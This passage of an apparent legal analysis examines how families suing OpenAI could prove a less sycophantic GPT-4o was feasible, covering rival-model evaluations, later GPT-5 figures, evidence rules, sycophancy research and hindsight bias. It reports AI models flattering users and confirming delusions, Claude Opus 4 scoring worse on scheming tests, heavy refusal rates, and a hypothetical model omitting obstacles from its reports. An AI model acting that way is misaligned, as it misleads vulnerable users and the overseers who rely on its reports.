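Even by choosing from 60 models, OpenAI would not have come close to halving the rate, whereas the alternative recipe halves it on average. Choosing works better as an addition to the alternative recipe, where it would probably have caught the model that scored 6.5%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the schedule of a narrow fine-tuning to look for safer versions and did not find good ones that had learned the task equally well. So a developer can't assume that one of its other runs would produce a much safer model.

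### The price of extra runs

The expert's cost depends mostly on how much of the training each run repeats. Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained ten base models with 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. Assuming a chip costs $2 an hour, each model would cost $30,000, and five runs of each of two recipes would cost $300,000. Repeating GPT-4o's first stage of training would cost far more, and repeating only its reinforcement learning would cost much less than repeating the first stage.

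*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer should keep training new models as long as the expected benefit of one more exceeds its cost. It also provides a method for estimating, from the models trained so far, the largest gain that another is likely to bring. A developer could show the result to a court as evidence that it had searched enough. In the paper's tests on credit and housing data, further gains became tiny after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

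Suppose, using invented prices, that another round of post-training costs OpenAI $500,000 and that the model will write one reply in each of a million dangerous conversations. Training a second model and choosing the safer one would lower the expected rate of harmful replies by about 0.6 percentage points, avoiding roughly 5,900 of them at $85 each. Training a sixth model would avoid about 1,100 more than training five, at around $460 each. For a small company whose model would face only 10,000 such conversations, the sixth would cost about $46,000 for each harmful reply avoided. A jury could therefore expect more repeated training from OpenAI than from a small company using the same recipe.

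## What competing models and later versions can prove

An expert needs OpenAI's checkpoints and a lot of computing time to repeat even part of GPT-4o's training. Rival chatbots are already trained, and sending them a few thousand test messages costs very little. If a rival's chatbot endorsed users' delusions much less often than GPT-4o did in early 2025, a family can argue that OpenAI could have done better too. OpenAI's later models support a similar argument. Both arguments start from a finished product that behaved better, so the family still has to identify something OpenAI should have done differently in training.

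### From a safer rival to a safer recipe

Suppose GPT-4o endorsed accusations against relatives in 12 of every 1,000 replies, and a rival's chatbot did so in 4. This would show that a company could run a chatbot with the lower rate, but not that training made the difference. The rival's model may have written 10 such replies per 1,000, with a filter blocking 6 of them, while GPT-4o had no such filter. Training would then account for at most 2 of the 8-reply difference.

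The users may differ too. A chatbot that people mostly use for programming will appear in few reports about suicide, regardless of how its developer trained it, so counting reported tragedies is a poor way to compare companies. The rival's model may also be slower, more expensive or less capable. And if it was built on a different base model, the same post-training might have affected GPT-4o differently.

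Even if training explains the whole gap between the two models, the rival developer usually keeps its training methods secret. An engineer can buy a competitor's ladder and measure its base, but nobody can work out the reward signal used in training by examining the finished model, even if its weights are public. The family would know that a better result was possible, but not what OpenAI should have changed.

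In California, where OpenAI has to justify its design, that might be enough to undermine testimony that no safer chatbot was feasible. In Texas, the family has to prove that a safer alternative existed and would probably want the rival's training records. The rival isn't a party to the case and would have good reason to resist a subpoena.

OpenAI can also use competing models as evidence. If every leading chatbot of the period endorsed delusions about as often as GPT-4o did, that would suggest no company had a practical remedy, though it could also mean that all the companies were seeking users' approval in the same way.

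In a good comparison, the expert sends the same conversations to models that were available on the same date and had similar abilities and running costs. The expert should turn off both companies' filters or put the same filter on both models, and count refusals as well as harmful replies. Getting the right versions may be the hardest part, because competitors also retire old models.

### The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic

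In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, so the results are better evidence about training than a comparison of the public products would be.

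OpenAI usually let the Claude models spend extra computing time reasoning before they answered, which GPT-4o doesn't do. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons" and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. It also made the tests difficult on purpose, so the failure rates don't show how often the models misbehave with ordinary users.

An expert comparing models' errors also has to count refusals. On questions designed to catch invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong, while a second refuses 10 and gets 36 of the other 90 wrong. The first makes fewer than half as many errors, but it gives only 15 correct answers, compared with the second model's 54. It is also wrong more often when it does answer, 50% of the time compared with 40%.

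In another test, OpenAI replayed chains of messages to the Claude models. Testers had found them by searching for messages that made particular OpenAI models disobey their instructions, so, as OpenAI pointed out, other models may have weaknesses that these messages didn't test. A family that replays its relative's conversations to a rival model has the same problem, since those conversations are in the lawsuit only because GPT-4o allegedly handled them badly.

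Suppose two chatbots each mishandle 10% of dangerous conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If an expert collects only conversations that the first chatbot mishandled, the second will mishandle about a tenth of them and look ten times safer, even though the two are equally safe. The expert can avoid this by using conversations chosen without regard to their outcome, or by adding a matching set that the second chatbot mishandled.

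Anthropic's half of the exercise is closer to the families' complaints. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious about misuse but were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed users' delusions. A family that offered Claude as proof that OpenAI could have trained its models not to confirm delusions would therefore be vulnerable on cross-examination.

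OpenAI's own o3 may be a better comparison. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models overall, or better (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). OpenAI can't claim it lacked access to o3's training recipe. But o3 costs more to run because it reasons before it replies. OpenAI also released it on 16 April 2025, five days after Adam Raine died.

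### Chatbots' answers to questions about suicide

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues compared how ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini respond to questions about suicide. They asked each chatbot 30 questions, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk, 100 times each, for 9,000 replies in all (HealthDay, 2025). They recorded whether the chatbot answered directly. A direct answer is useful when someone asks for suicide statistics and dangerous when someone asks about methods, so a chatbot couldn't do well by refusing everything.

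None of the chatbots directly answered the very high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude reliably answered the very low-risk ones. The chatbots were much less consistent on the questions in between. Overall, Claude answered directly more often than ChatGPT, and Gemini did so much less often. A jury couldn't tell from this ranking which was safest, because Gemini also held back on harmless questions.

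OpenAI could cite the study as evidence that ChatGPT was as careful as its rivals with the most dangerous questions. The families would reply that answering single questions is a different problem from handling a conversation that has gone on for months. Both would be right, because asking each question 100 times gives a precise rate for that question but can't reveal a tendency that emerges only after hundreds of messages.

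### Other carmakers' safeguards in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Car manufacturers have already disputed this kind of evidence. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. As he reached down for a phone he had dropped, the car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

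Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a country road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have used geofencing, or blocking a feature outside the places it was designed for. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, told jurors that other manufacturers were already doing this (Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025)). The plaintiffs' main example was General Motors' Super Cruise, which Cadillac offered.

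Tesla (2025) disputed the comparison after the trial. It said that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing. The CT6 let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Cadillac had to decide in advance which roads were suitable. Autopilot required hands on the wheel and followed lane markings, not maps. The plaintiffs separately claimed that the car should have braked by itself. Tesla said it had challenged them to name any 2019 car that would have stopped, and that they never tried.

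One Cadillac is enough to show that a manufacturer could build geofencing. It is much weaker evidence that leaving geofencing out was unreasonable, because other manufacturers also left it out and the two systems differ. The same would be true of a single chatbot that refused to discuss delusions at all. American courts generally treat common industry practice as evidence of what was reasonable, but not as conclusive, so Tesla's figure of 70 models doesn't settle the matter either.

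The plaintiffs also had trouble proving that geofencing would have prevented the crash. Their experts conceded that it wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida still let the jury decide. In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), she reasoned that the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that they didn't have to rule out every other possibility to get to trial. OpenAI is likely to face a similar ruling if it argues that a user might have gotten the same encouragement from another chatbot.

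On 1 August 2025, the jury returned a verdict of $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jurors had also heard claims about driver monitoring, braking and warnings, so the verdict doesn't show how much the Cadillac mattered to them.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, where the case was listed as pending in July.

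Business groups supporting Tesla argue that the verdict will discourage safety features. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says the plaintiffs faulted the Model S for lacking certain safeguards only because it had others, so Tesla might have faced less liability if it had left out driver assistance altogether. An AI developer sued over good but inadequate crisis safeguards could make the same complaint. The argument is less convincing if the feature itself creates the danger, as the plaintiffs said of Autopilot and the families say of GPT-4o's warmth.

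### What ChatGPT already refused to do

The Raines compare how ChatGPT handles self-harm with how it handles copyright. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, their complaint says OpenAI had technology that could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and already used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

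This comparison avoids most of the problems with comparing ChatGPT to rival models. The date, the company, the users and the underlying model are the same, and OpenAI can't say the method was someone else's secret. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse a whole category of requests when it wanted to.

ChatGPT's copyright protection is weaker evidence about training. The news publishers' case shows that OpenAI had a filter against reproducing protected text, so at least some of the protection worked outside the model. A company can also train a model to refuse requests for protected text, as Meta did with Llama. The Raines would need OpenAI's records to find out how much of ChatGPT's behaviour came from the filter and how much came from training.

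The two tasks also differ in difficulty. Software can compare a reply with the text of a known book, but a message such as "I just want it all to stop" might be about suicide or a noisy neighbour. Misjudging such a message also does more harm. Someone who can't get a song's lyrics from ChatGPT can look them up elsewhere, whereas someone in despair might take a sudden refusal as another rejection.

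OpenAI could add that suicidal messages are rare. It has estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intentions. Suppose a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 450 of the 500 with such signs and nearly 10,000 others, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

That would be a good reason not to end a conversation over one warning, but Adam's account had many. The law firm Tyson & Mendes says that OpenAI's moderation system reportedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence that he was in acute distress. Hundreds of warnings about one user are very unlikely to all be mistakes. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* made a similar argument about a Tesla that had detected the stop sign and the parked SUV but didn't brake or sound an alarm.

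OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT did nothing. Even if the Raines are right that it should have done more, the flagged messages mostly support a claim about ChatGPT's safeguards. If the moderation system detected the danger and the product continued as before, OpenAI could have fixed that without retraining GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's figures for its later models

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model by then, to respond better to people in distress. It published the results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped, some by writing ideal replies and some by rating the models' replies. OpenAI measured the change in three ways:

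| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Replies meeting OpenAI's standards in automated tests, August and October | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% (507 replies) |

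The first two measures compare versions of GPT-5 released seven weeks apart. They show that OpenAI could greatly improve a model within months of making distress a priority. But in September OpenAI had also begun testing a system that could switch individual messages in sensitive conversations to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects (statement by Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model," so a family can't credit all of it to retraining.

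The automated tests probably isolate the model better, and they show how much the choice of test matters. In the tests on psychosis, mania and delusions, the share of inadequate replies fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, compared with a 65% fall in real traffic. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong and scored the replies against the same kind of detailed guidance it had used to train the model.

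For the families, the clinicians' ratings matter most because they include GPT-4o. To meet the more-likely-than-not standard, undesirable replies must have fallen by more than 50%. Only the figure for suicide is above that, and only slightly. If each model wrote half of those 630 replies and half of GPT-4o's were undesirable, the true fall could be anywhere from about 40% to 62% because of sampling error. The 39% figure for delusions would be too low for someone like Stein-Erik Soelberg, although an average over difficult test conversations may not apply to his conversations.

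The ratings are also somewhat subjective. Clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of replies, and a group that helped write the ideal answers may have preferred a model trained to imitate those answers. More importantly, GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides its training on distress. The comparison shows what OpenAI could achieve with a newer model in October 2025, but a family still has to show what OpenAI could have achieved with GPT-4o at the legally relevant time.

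OpenAI also tested the October model on long conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of longer conversations chosen because failure was likely. This test is closer to the Raines' complaint than any test of single questions. A jury would want to see GPT-4o's score on the same set, and the family should ask for it in discovery.

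A later version of a product can be safer without any change to how the model was trained. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model, short summaries of safety-related context. Its safe-response performance improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others, while users showed no meaningful preference either way in everyday chats. A family could cite the summaries as a safer design for ChatGPT, but they wouldn't show that OpenAI had trained the underlying model badly.

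### When a jury can hear about a later fix

A company might hesitate to make repairs if every repair became evidence against it. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 therefore bars using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. A judge can admit evidence of the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes that.

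Rule 407 covers measures that a defendant takes after the injury, not all measures taken after the product's release. In Emily Lyons's federal case, the killings happened in August 2025. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update that April, so the rule doesn't exclude the withdrawal. The October update came after the killings, so Lyons can't use it to prove that the design was defective.

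She might still be able to use it if OpenAI's witnesses testify that nobody could have trained a chatbot to question delusions reliably. But OpenAI can probably keep the evidence out by conceding that it could have trained a more sceptical model and arguing that the model would have been worse for most people. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a man had injured his hand in a snow thrower, and the manufacturer argued that a safety device wasn't worth its drawbacks. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind San Francisco's federal judges, held that this argument did not dispute the device's feasibility.

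In *Pau v. Yosemite Park* (1991), the same appeals court held that Rule 407 doesn't cover measures taken by non-defendants. So if Anthropic improved Claude after the killings, the rule wouldn't exclude that evidence, though a judge might find it irrelevant. Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it, which could help a plaintiff show jurors a company's own account of what went wrong.

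California is more generous to plaintiffs. Its Evidence Code excludes later measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" but doesn't mention defective products. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed a crash on the aluminium gearbox of his Scout, an off-road vehicle. The manufacturer switched to malleable iron after the accident. The California Supreme Court held that the jury could hear about the change because the exclusion doesn't apply to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a danger in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial.

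The two estates in the Soelberg case could therefore present different evidence about the same killings. In state court, Suzanne Adams's estate could offer the October update as evidence that GPT-4o's design was defective. In federal court, Soelberg's estate could offer the update only for a limited purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible.

Whether the families can use a later fix as evidence depends largely on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design under both strict liability and negligence. If both claims go to trial, the judge can admit a later fix on the strict liability claim and tell jurors to ignore it on the negligence claim, which they may find difficult. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service and only the negligence claims survive, the families can't rely on *Ault* to get a later fix admitted.

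Under the EU directive, a later update doesn't by itself make the earlier version defective.

Tesla's recall shows how specific the evidence from a later fix can be. The company recalled its driver-assistance software years after the Key Largo crash. Before trial, Cummings said this remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee's record of inattention would have got him suspended from Autopilot that day. She could apply the new suspension rule to his driving record, which included 23 "strikeouts", or temporary lockouts for inattention, in three months. An expert on chatbots can replay a user's messages to a retrained model but can't be nearly as sure how the user would have responded to its answers.

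### Improvements that don't extend to everything

A change that makes models safer in most respects can make a particular model less safe in another. In the joint evaluation, OpenAI found that models that reasoned before answering generally did best. But on its tests for scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge, Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it.

A later version could also be better in some ways and worse in others. Suppose a developer's new model takes fewer improper actions in workplace tasks than the old one, but more often fails to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. Someone harmed by the old model's improper action could cite the new one as evidence that the developer was able to reduce that behaviour, but the new model would not give similar evidence to someone harmed because the old one failed to mention an obstacle.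 If either of them offered the whole new model as the safer design, the developer would be entitled to show the jury both results.

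## Judging the choice by what was known at release

OpenAI's later models show what the company could do by the time it trained them. To judge its earlier choices, a court needs evidence of what was possible at the time, and research papers are a good source because they are dated. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, researchers had measured sycophancy in several chatbots and published a way to reduce it. How much this research helps a family's case depends on what the researchers tested and which version of GPT-4o the family's relative used.

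### From a published technique to a feasible one

A paper proves that an idea was public on a certain date and that it worked at least once, in the setting the researchers chose. Experts should check which version they cite, because researchers often add results after first posting a paper. For example, the warmth study's comparison with a "cold" GPT-4o appears only in the 2026 version, so a family can't argue that OpenAI should have read it in 2025.

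Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind published one of the clearest early remedies for sycophancy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and turned them into true or false claims. They added to each claim the opinion of an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with it, then fine-tuned models to give the right answer whatever the professor thought. They left out any claim that a model got wrong when it saw no opinion, because a model can't learn to put the truth above a user's opinion if it doesn't know the truth.

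Before this training, the larger models rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but tended to accept them if the user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected them almost every time. On questions with no right answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's opinion between 4.7% and 10% less often.

An expert who wants to say that OpenAI could have used this technique on GPT-4o has four more things to check:

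- Whether other teams got the same result. One success may not carry over, as with the changed training instructions for reward hacking, which didn't help every team that tried them.
- Whether the technique works on a model of similar size. Wei and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, which answers most of this objection. Their smallest model shows why size matters, because after the extra training it always agreed with the wrong sums.
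- Whether the technique fits the rest of the developer's recipe. Google's models had learned to follow instructions through fine-tuning alone. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which might have undone the lesson.
- Whether the technique changes the behaviour that caused the harm. The researchers tested single messages with a choice between "Agree" and "Disagree", which are very different from months of conversation about a user's fears.

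The last two points are the weakest for a family. Wei and colleagues also didn't test whether their models still agreed with correct sums, so a model that had just learned to disagree would have done well on the arithmetic. They presented their results as evidence for the general approach and didn't claim that it cures every kind of sycophancy.

In Texas, a family would need an expert to try the technique on a model much closer to GPT-4o. The paper is more useful in a negligence claim, because OpenAI could have tried the idea quickly. The extra training took about six hours on 512 chips for the largest model and did not lower performance on standard tests. A jury could reasonably ask why OpenAI never tried anything similar, if its records show that it didn't.

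### What researchers had found before GPT-4o

Research that offers no remedy can still show that a developer should have been looking for a problem. Wei and colleagues report that Perez and colleagues (2022) found Anthropic's larger models more likely to repeat a user's views. Reinforcement learning from human preferences did not reduce this tendency and sometimes increased it. OpenAI could fairly reply that these were multiple-choice tests of another company's internal models.

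That reply became weaker in October 2023, when Anthropic researchers found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which were already in public use and included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often gave up correct answers when the user asked if they were sure, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, though GPT-4 was affected least.

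The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred.

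"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reported a clearer problem in the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with a user's false belief above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time.

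Sharma and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. At the start of each conversation they showed the reward model, they added a request from the user for truthful answers and a promise from the assistant to give them. The replies that the reward model scored highest were then less sycophantic. OpenAI could have tried this with very little effort. But the researchers used the altered reward model only to choose among replies that a model had already written, not to train one, so the experiment doesn't show how well the remedy would work during reinforcement learning.

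OpenAI can cite contrary evidence from the same year. In a footnote, Wei and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy. The two papers' results probably differ because they tested different things. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without being swayed by a stated political opinion and still change its answer when a user challenges it.

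By May 2024, OpenAI had public warning that its own earlier models tended to agree with users, and at least two inexpensive ideas for reducing the problem. Neither paper concerned suicide or delusions. A family would still have to persuade the jury that a developer should have expected a model that goes along with a user's mistake about who wrote a poem to also go along with a user's delusion that the neighbours are plotting against them.

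### What later research can still prove

Later research found that the link between human ratings and flattery is less simple than it first appeared. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the first collection, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The preference for the more agreeable reply was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

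OpenAI could use those averages to argue that its users' ratings were not an obvious source of danger. But a family could point to conversations in which users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. The gap for these was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where ordinary users vote for the reply they like better. It was −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values, with raters from five countries. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is probably the most similar to ChatGPT's thumbs-up data, though its voters compare two replies while ChatGPT's users usually rate one.

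Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found causes of inappropriate agreement other than human ratings. A small model trained on an AI model's grades agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often when the grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness than when they played those values down. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. OpenAI might use the second result to blame ChatGPT's memory feature instead of GPT-4o's training, especially as it said in May 2025 that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse.

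The Meta team suggests checking whether ratings reward agreement with false claims, then rebalancing the data before training. It published the paper in October 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so a family can't cite it to show what OpenAI should have known.

The family can still use the paper's measurements to argue that users' approval encouraged the wrong kind of agreement. A court has to decide both whether an alternative recipe would have worked and whether OpenAI could have known to try it. Later studies can help show whether it would have worked, and so can an expert's retraining experiment, which necessarily happens years after the choice. But to show what OpenAI could have known, the family needs evidence from before the training.

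| Date | Study or event | Models and result | Main limits | Use against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Perez and colleagues | Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters; larger ones repeated users' views more | Multiple-choice tests; internal models | Warning before the original release |
| August 2023 | Wei and colleagues | Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters; extra training cut repetition of users' opinions by 4.7–10% | Fixed question format; failed on sums with the smallest model | Remedy worth trying before the original release |
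| October 2023 | Sharma and colleagues | Five assistants, including GPT-4; all were sycophantic | Mostly factual tasks; no model trained with the altered reward model | Warning, and a remedy worth trying, before the original release |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | | | First release date |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases and withdraws an update | GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic | Several changes at once | Evidence of what OpenAI knew from then on |
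| July 2025 | Ibrahim and colleagues, first version | Five models, including GPT-4o; warmth training increased errors | Added warmth to finished models | Only against later updates |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 | 65–80% fewer undesired replies to people in distress | Newer model, with other safeguards | Too late for earlier versions |
| October 2026 | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Three sets of ratings and 14 finished models; several causes of inappropriate agreement | Training experiment used one small model | Evidence about causes, not about what OpenAI knew |

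### A model with several release dates

Each major update to GPT-4o gave OpenAI a chance to change its post-training. If a family proposes such a change, the fairest test is whether it was known when OpenAI trained the update their relative was using. A technique published in December 2024 would have come too late for the original release, but OpenAI could perhaps have used it in the April 2025 update.

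The first stage of training, which produces the base model, may have taken place well before an update's release, because OpenAI can reuse the same base model for the post-training of several updates. If a family proposes cleaning the text used to train the base model, the court should ask what OpenAI could have known when it trained that model, even if their relative used a much later update.

A company also needs time to act on what it reads. Suppose OpenAI settled the recipe for an update in March and released the update in late April. A paper published on 10 April would have come too late to affect the training, but if it revealed a serious danger, OpenAI might still have had to delay the release.

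Adam Raine's conversations ran from September 2024 to April 2025, so he may have used more than one version of the model. His parents could focus on the last update before his conversations became dangerous. The 2022 and 2023 papers are early enough whichever update they choose, and OpenAI would have had more time to act on them before a later update.

OpenAI also learned more about its users over time. In its post of 2 May 2025, it said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. This helps OpenAI defend the original release more than an update from early 2025, when it had a year of users' conversations to learn from. By then, OpenAI's written principles for its models also discouraged sycophancy, so its staff had already recognised flattery as a fault.

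After April 2025, OpenAI could no longer claim not to know how badly a GPT-4o update could go wrong. On 29 April, it promised to refine its "core training techniques" to steer the model away from sycophancy. But it had just restored an earlier version, which it had trained before learning this. If the restored version harmed someone that summer, a court might find it hard to call the original training careless based on what OpenAI learned later. The person's family would have a better argument that OpenAI should have replaced or retrained that version once it knew more.

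### When a whole industry leaves out a precaution

OpenAI might argue that in 2024 no leading company tested its chatbots for sycophancy before release or used special training data to reduce it. Even if true, this would not be a complete defence to a negligence claim. The best-known American decision on this point concerns two tugs without working radios.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug received them because the masters' personal radios weren't working. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the federal appeals court in New York held the tugs responsible. Hand (1932) wrote for the court that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole industry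 "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

Hand held the tugs to a standard they could have met. He found that a suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if the crew maintained it, and would have given the masters a forecast that should have persuaded them to take shelter. A family suing OpenAI would also have to show that the technique was available and likely to help. A technique that researchers had tested on multiple-choice questions was much less proven in 2024 than a tug's radio was in 1928.

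He also had unusually good evidence of what careful people did at the time. That afternoon, before anyone had lost a barge or hired a lawyer, four other tows took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater after the first master received a forecast milder than the one the *Montrose* and *Hooper* missed that evening. In a chatbot case, the closest equivalent would be a rival's records from early 2024 showing that it tested for flattery, or gave less weight to users' approval, before anyone sued.

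Hand was more careful with evidence given after the event. The *Hooper*'s master testified that he would have turned back if he had received the evening forecast, but the lawyer's question had called it a "storm warning". The forecast had predicted only "fresh to strong" winds, so Hand gave the answer less weight. An expert who asks whether a careful engineer would have ignored "the 2023 warnings about ChatGPT" makes the same mistake as the lawyer, because the wording assumes that the papers predicted what happened.

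### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was because we know it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted in 2003) gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked them to estimate the chance of each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. The others also read a sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it was true.

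Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. This difference was the largest in 24 such comparisons, but in every one, the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution after sharp defeats. In one group of students, those told of a British victory rated this fact's relevance 5.78 out of 7, while those told nothing about the result rated it 4.28. Jurors could judge research papers in a similar way. In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* was one of many papers on the faults of language models, but a juror who knows how Adam Raine died may see it as an obvious warning.

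Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the bias in a negligence case. They had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording about a drawbridge that might cause a flood if ice or a loose boat became stuck beneath it. A winter operator would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. The study used Hand's 1947 formula, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the damage multiplied by the probability of that damage, so the city should hire an operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

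Of the students who heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, 24% chose to hire the operator. Of those who heard nearly identical evidence at a trial after a flood, 57% held the city liable for not hiring one. The Jury Expert describes a similar experiment by Hastie and colleagues (1999) about a railway. Of the participants who judged beforehand, 33% said the railway should not operate, but 67% of those who knew that a train had crashed and spilled toxins found the company negligent.

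These gaps are large, but researchers are less sure how large the bias usually is. The drawbridge study had so few students that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The participants also decided alone, without a jury's discussion, and Kamin and Rachlinski gave them no instructions on the burden of proof.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists two failures and one success, a study of 890 people by Chen and colleagues (2021). FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the same team repeated a related experiment with 608 people and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a person who knows the outcome would then give a higher estimate than a person who doesn't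 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. That effect is large enough to change a close verdict, but small enough that jurors can still tell a careful company from a careless one.

Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people judging beforehand may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, so the students at the planning meeting were not necessarily right. A developer under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake. Under California's risk-benefit test, jurors may use hindsight when they judge the danger, so hindsight bias matters mainly when they decide what was feasible.

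### How obvious a technique was before anyone published it

Hindsight can also make an invention look easier than it was. Once an expert has read the paper that proposed balancing users' ratings according to whether the user was right, they can't know whether they would have come up with the idea on their own, though they might say that any competent team would have.

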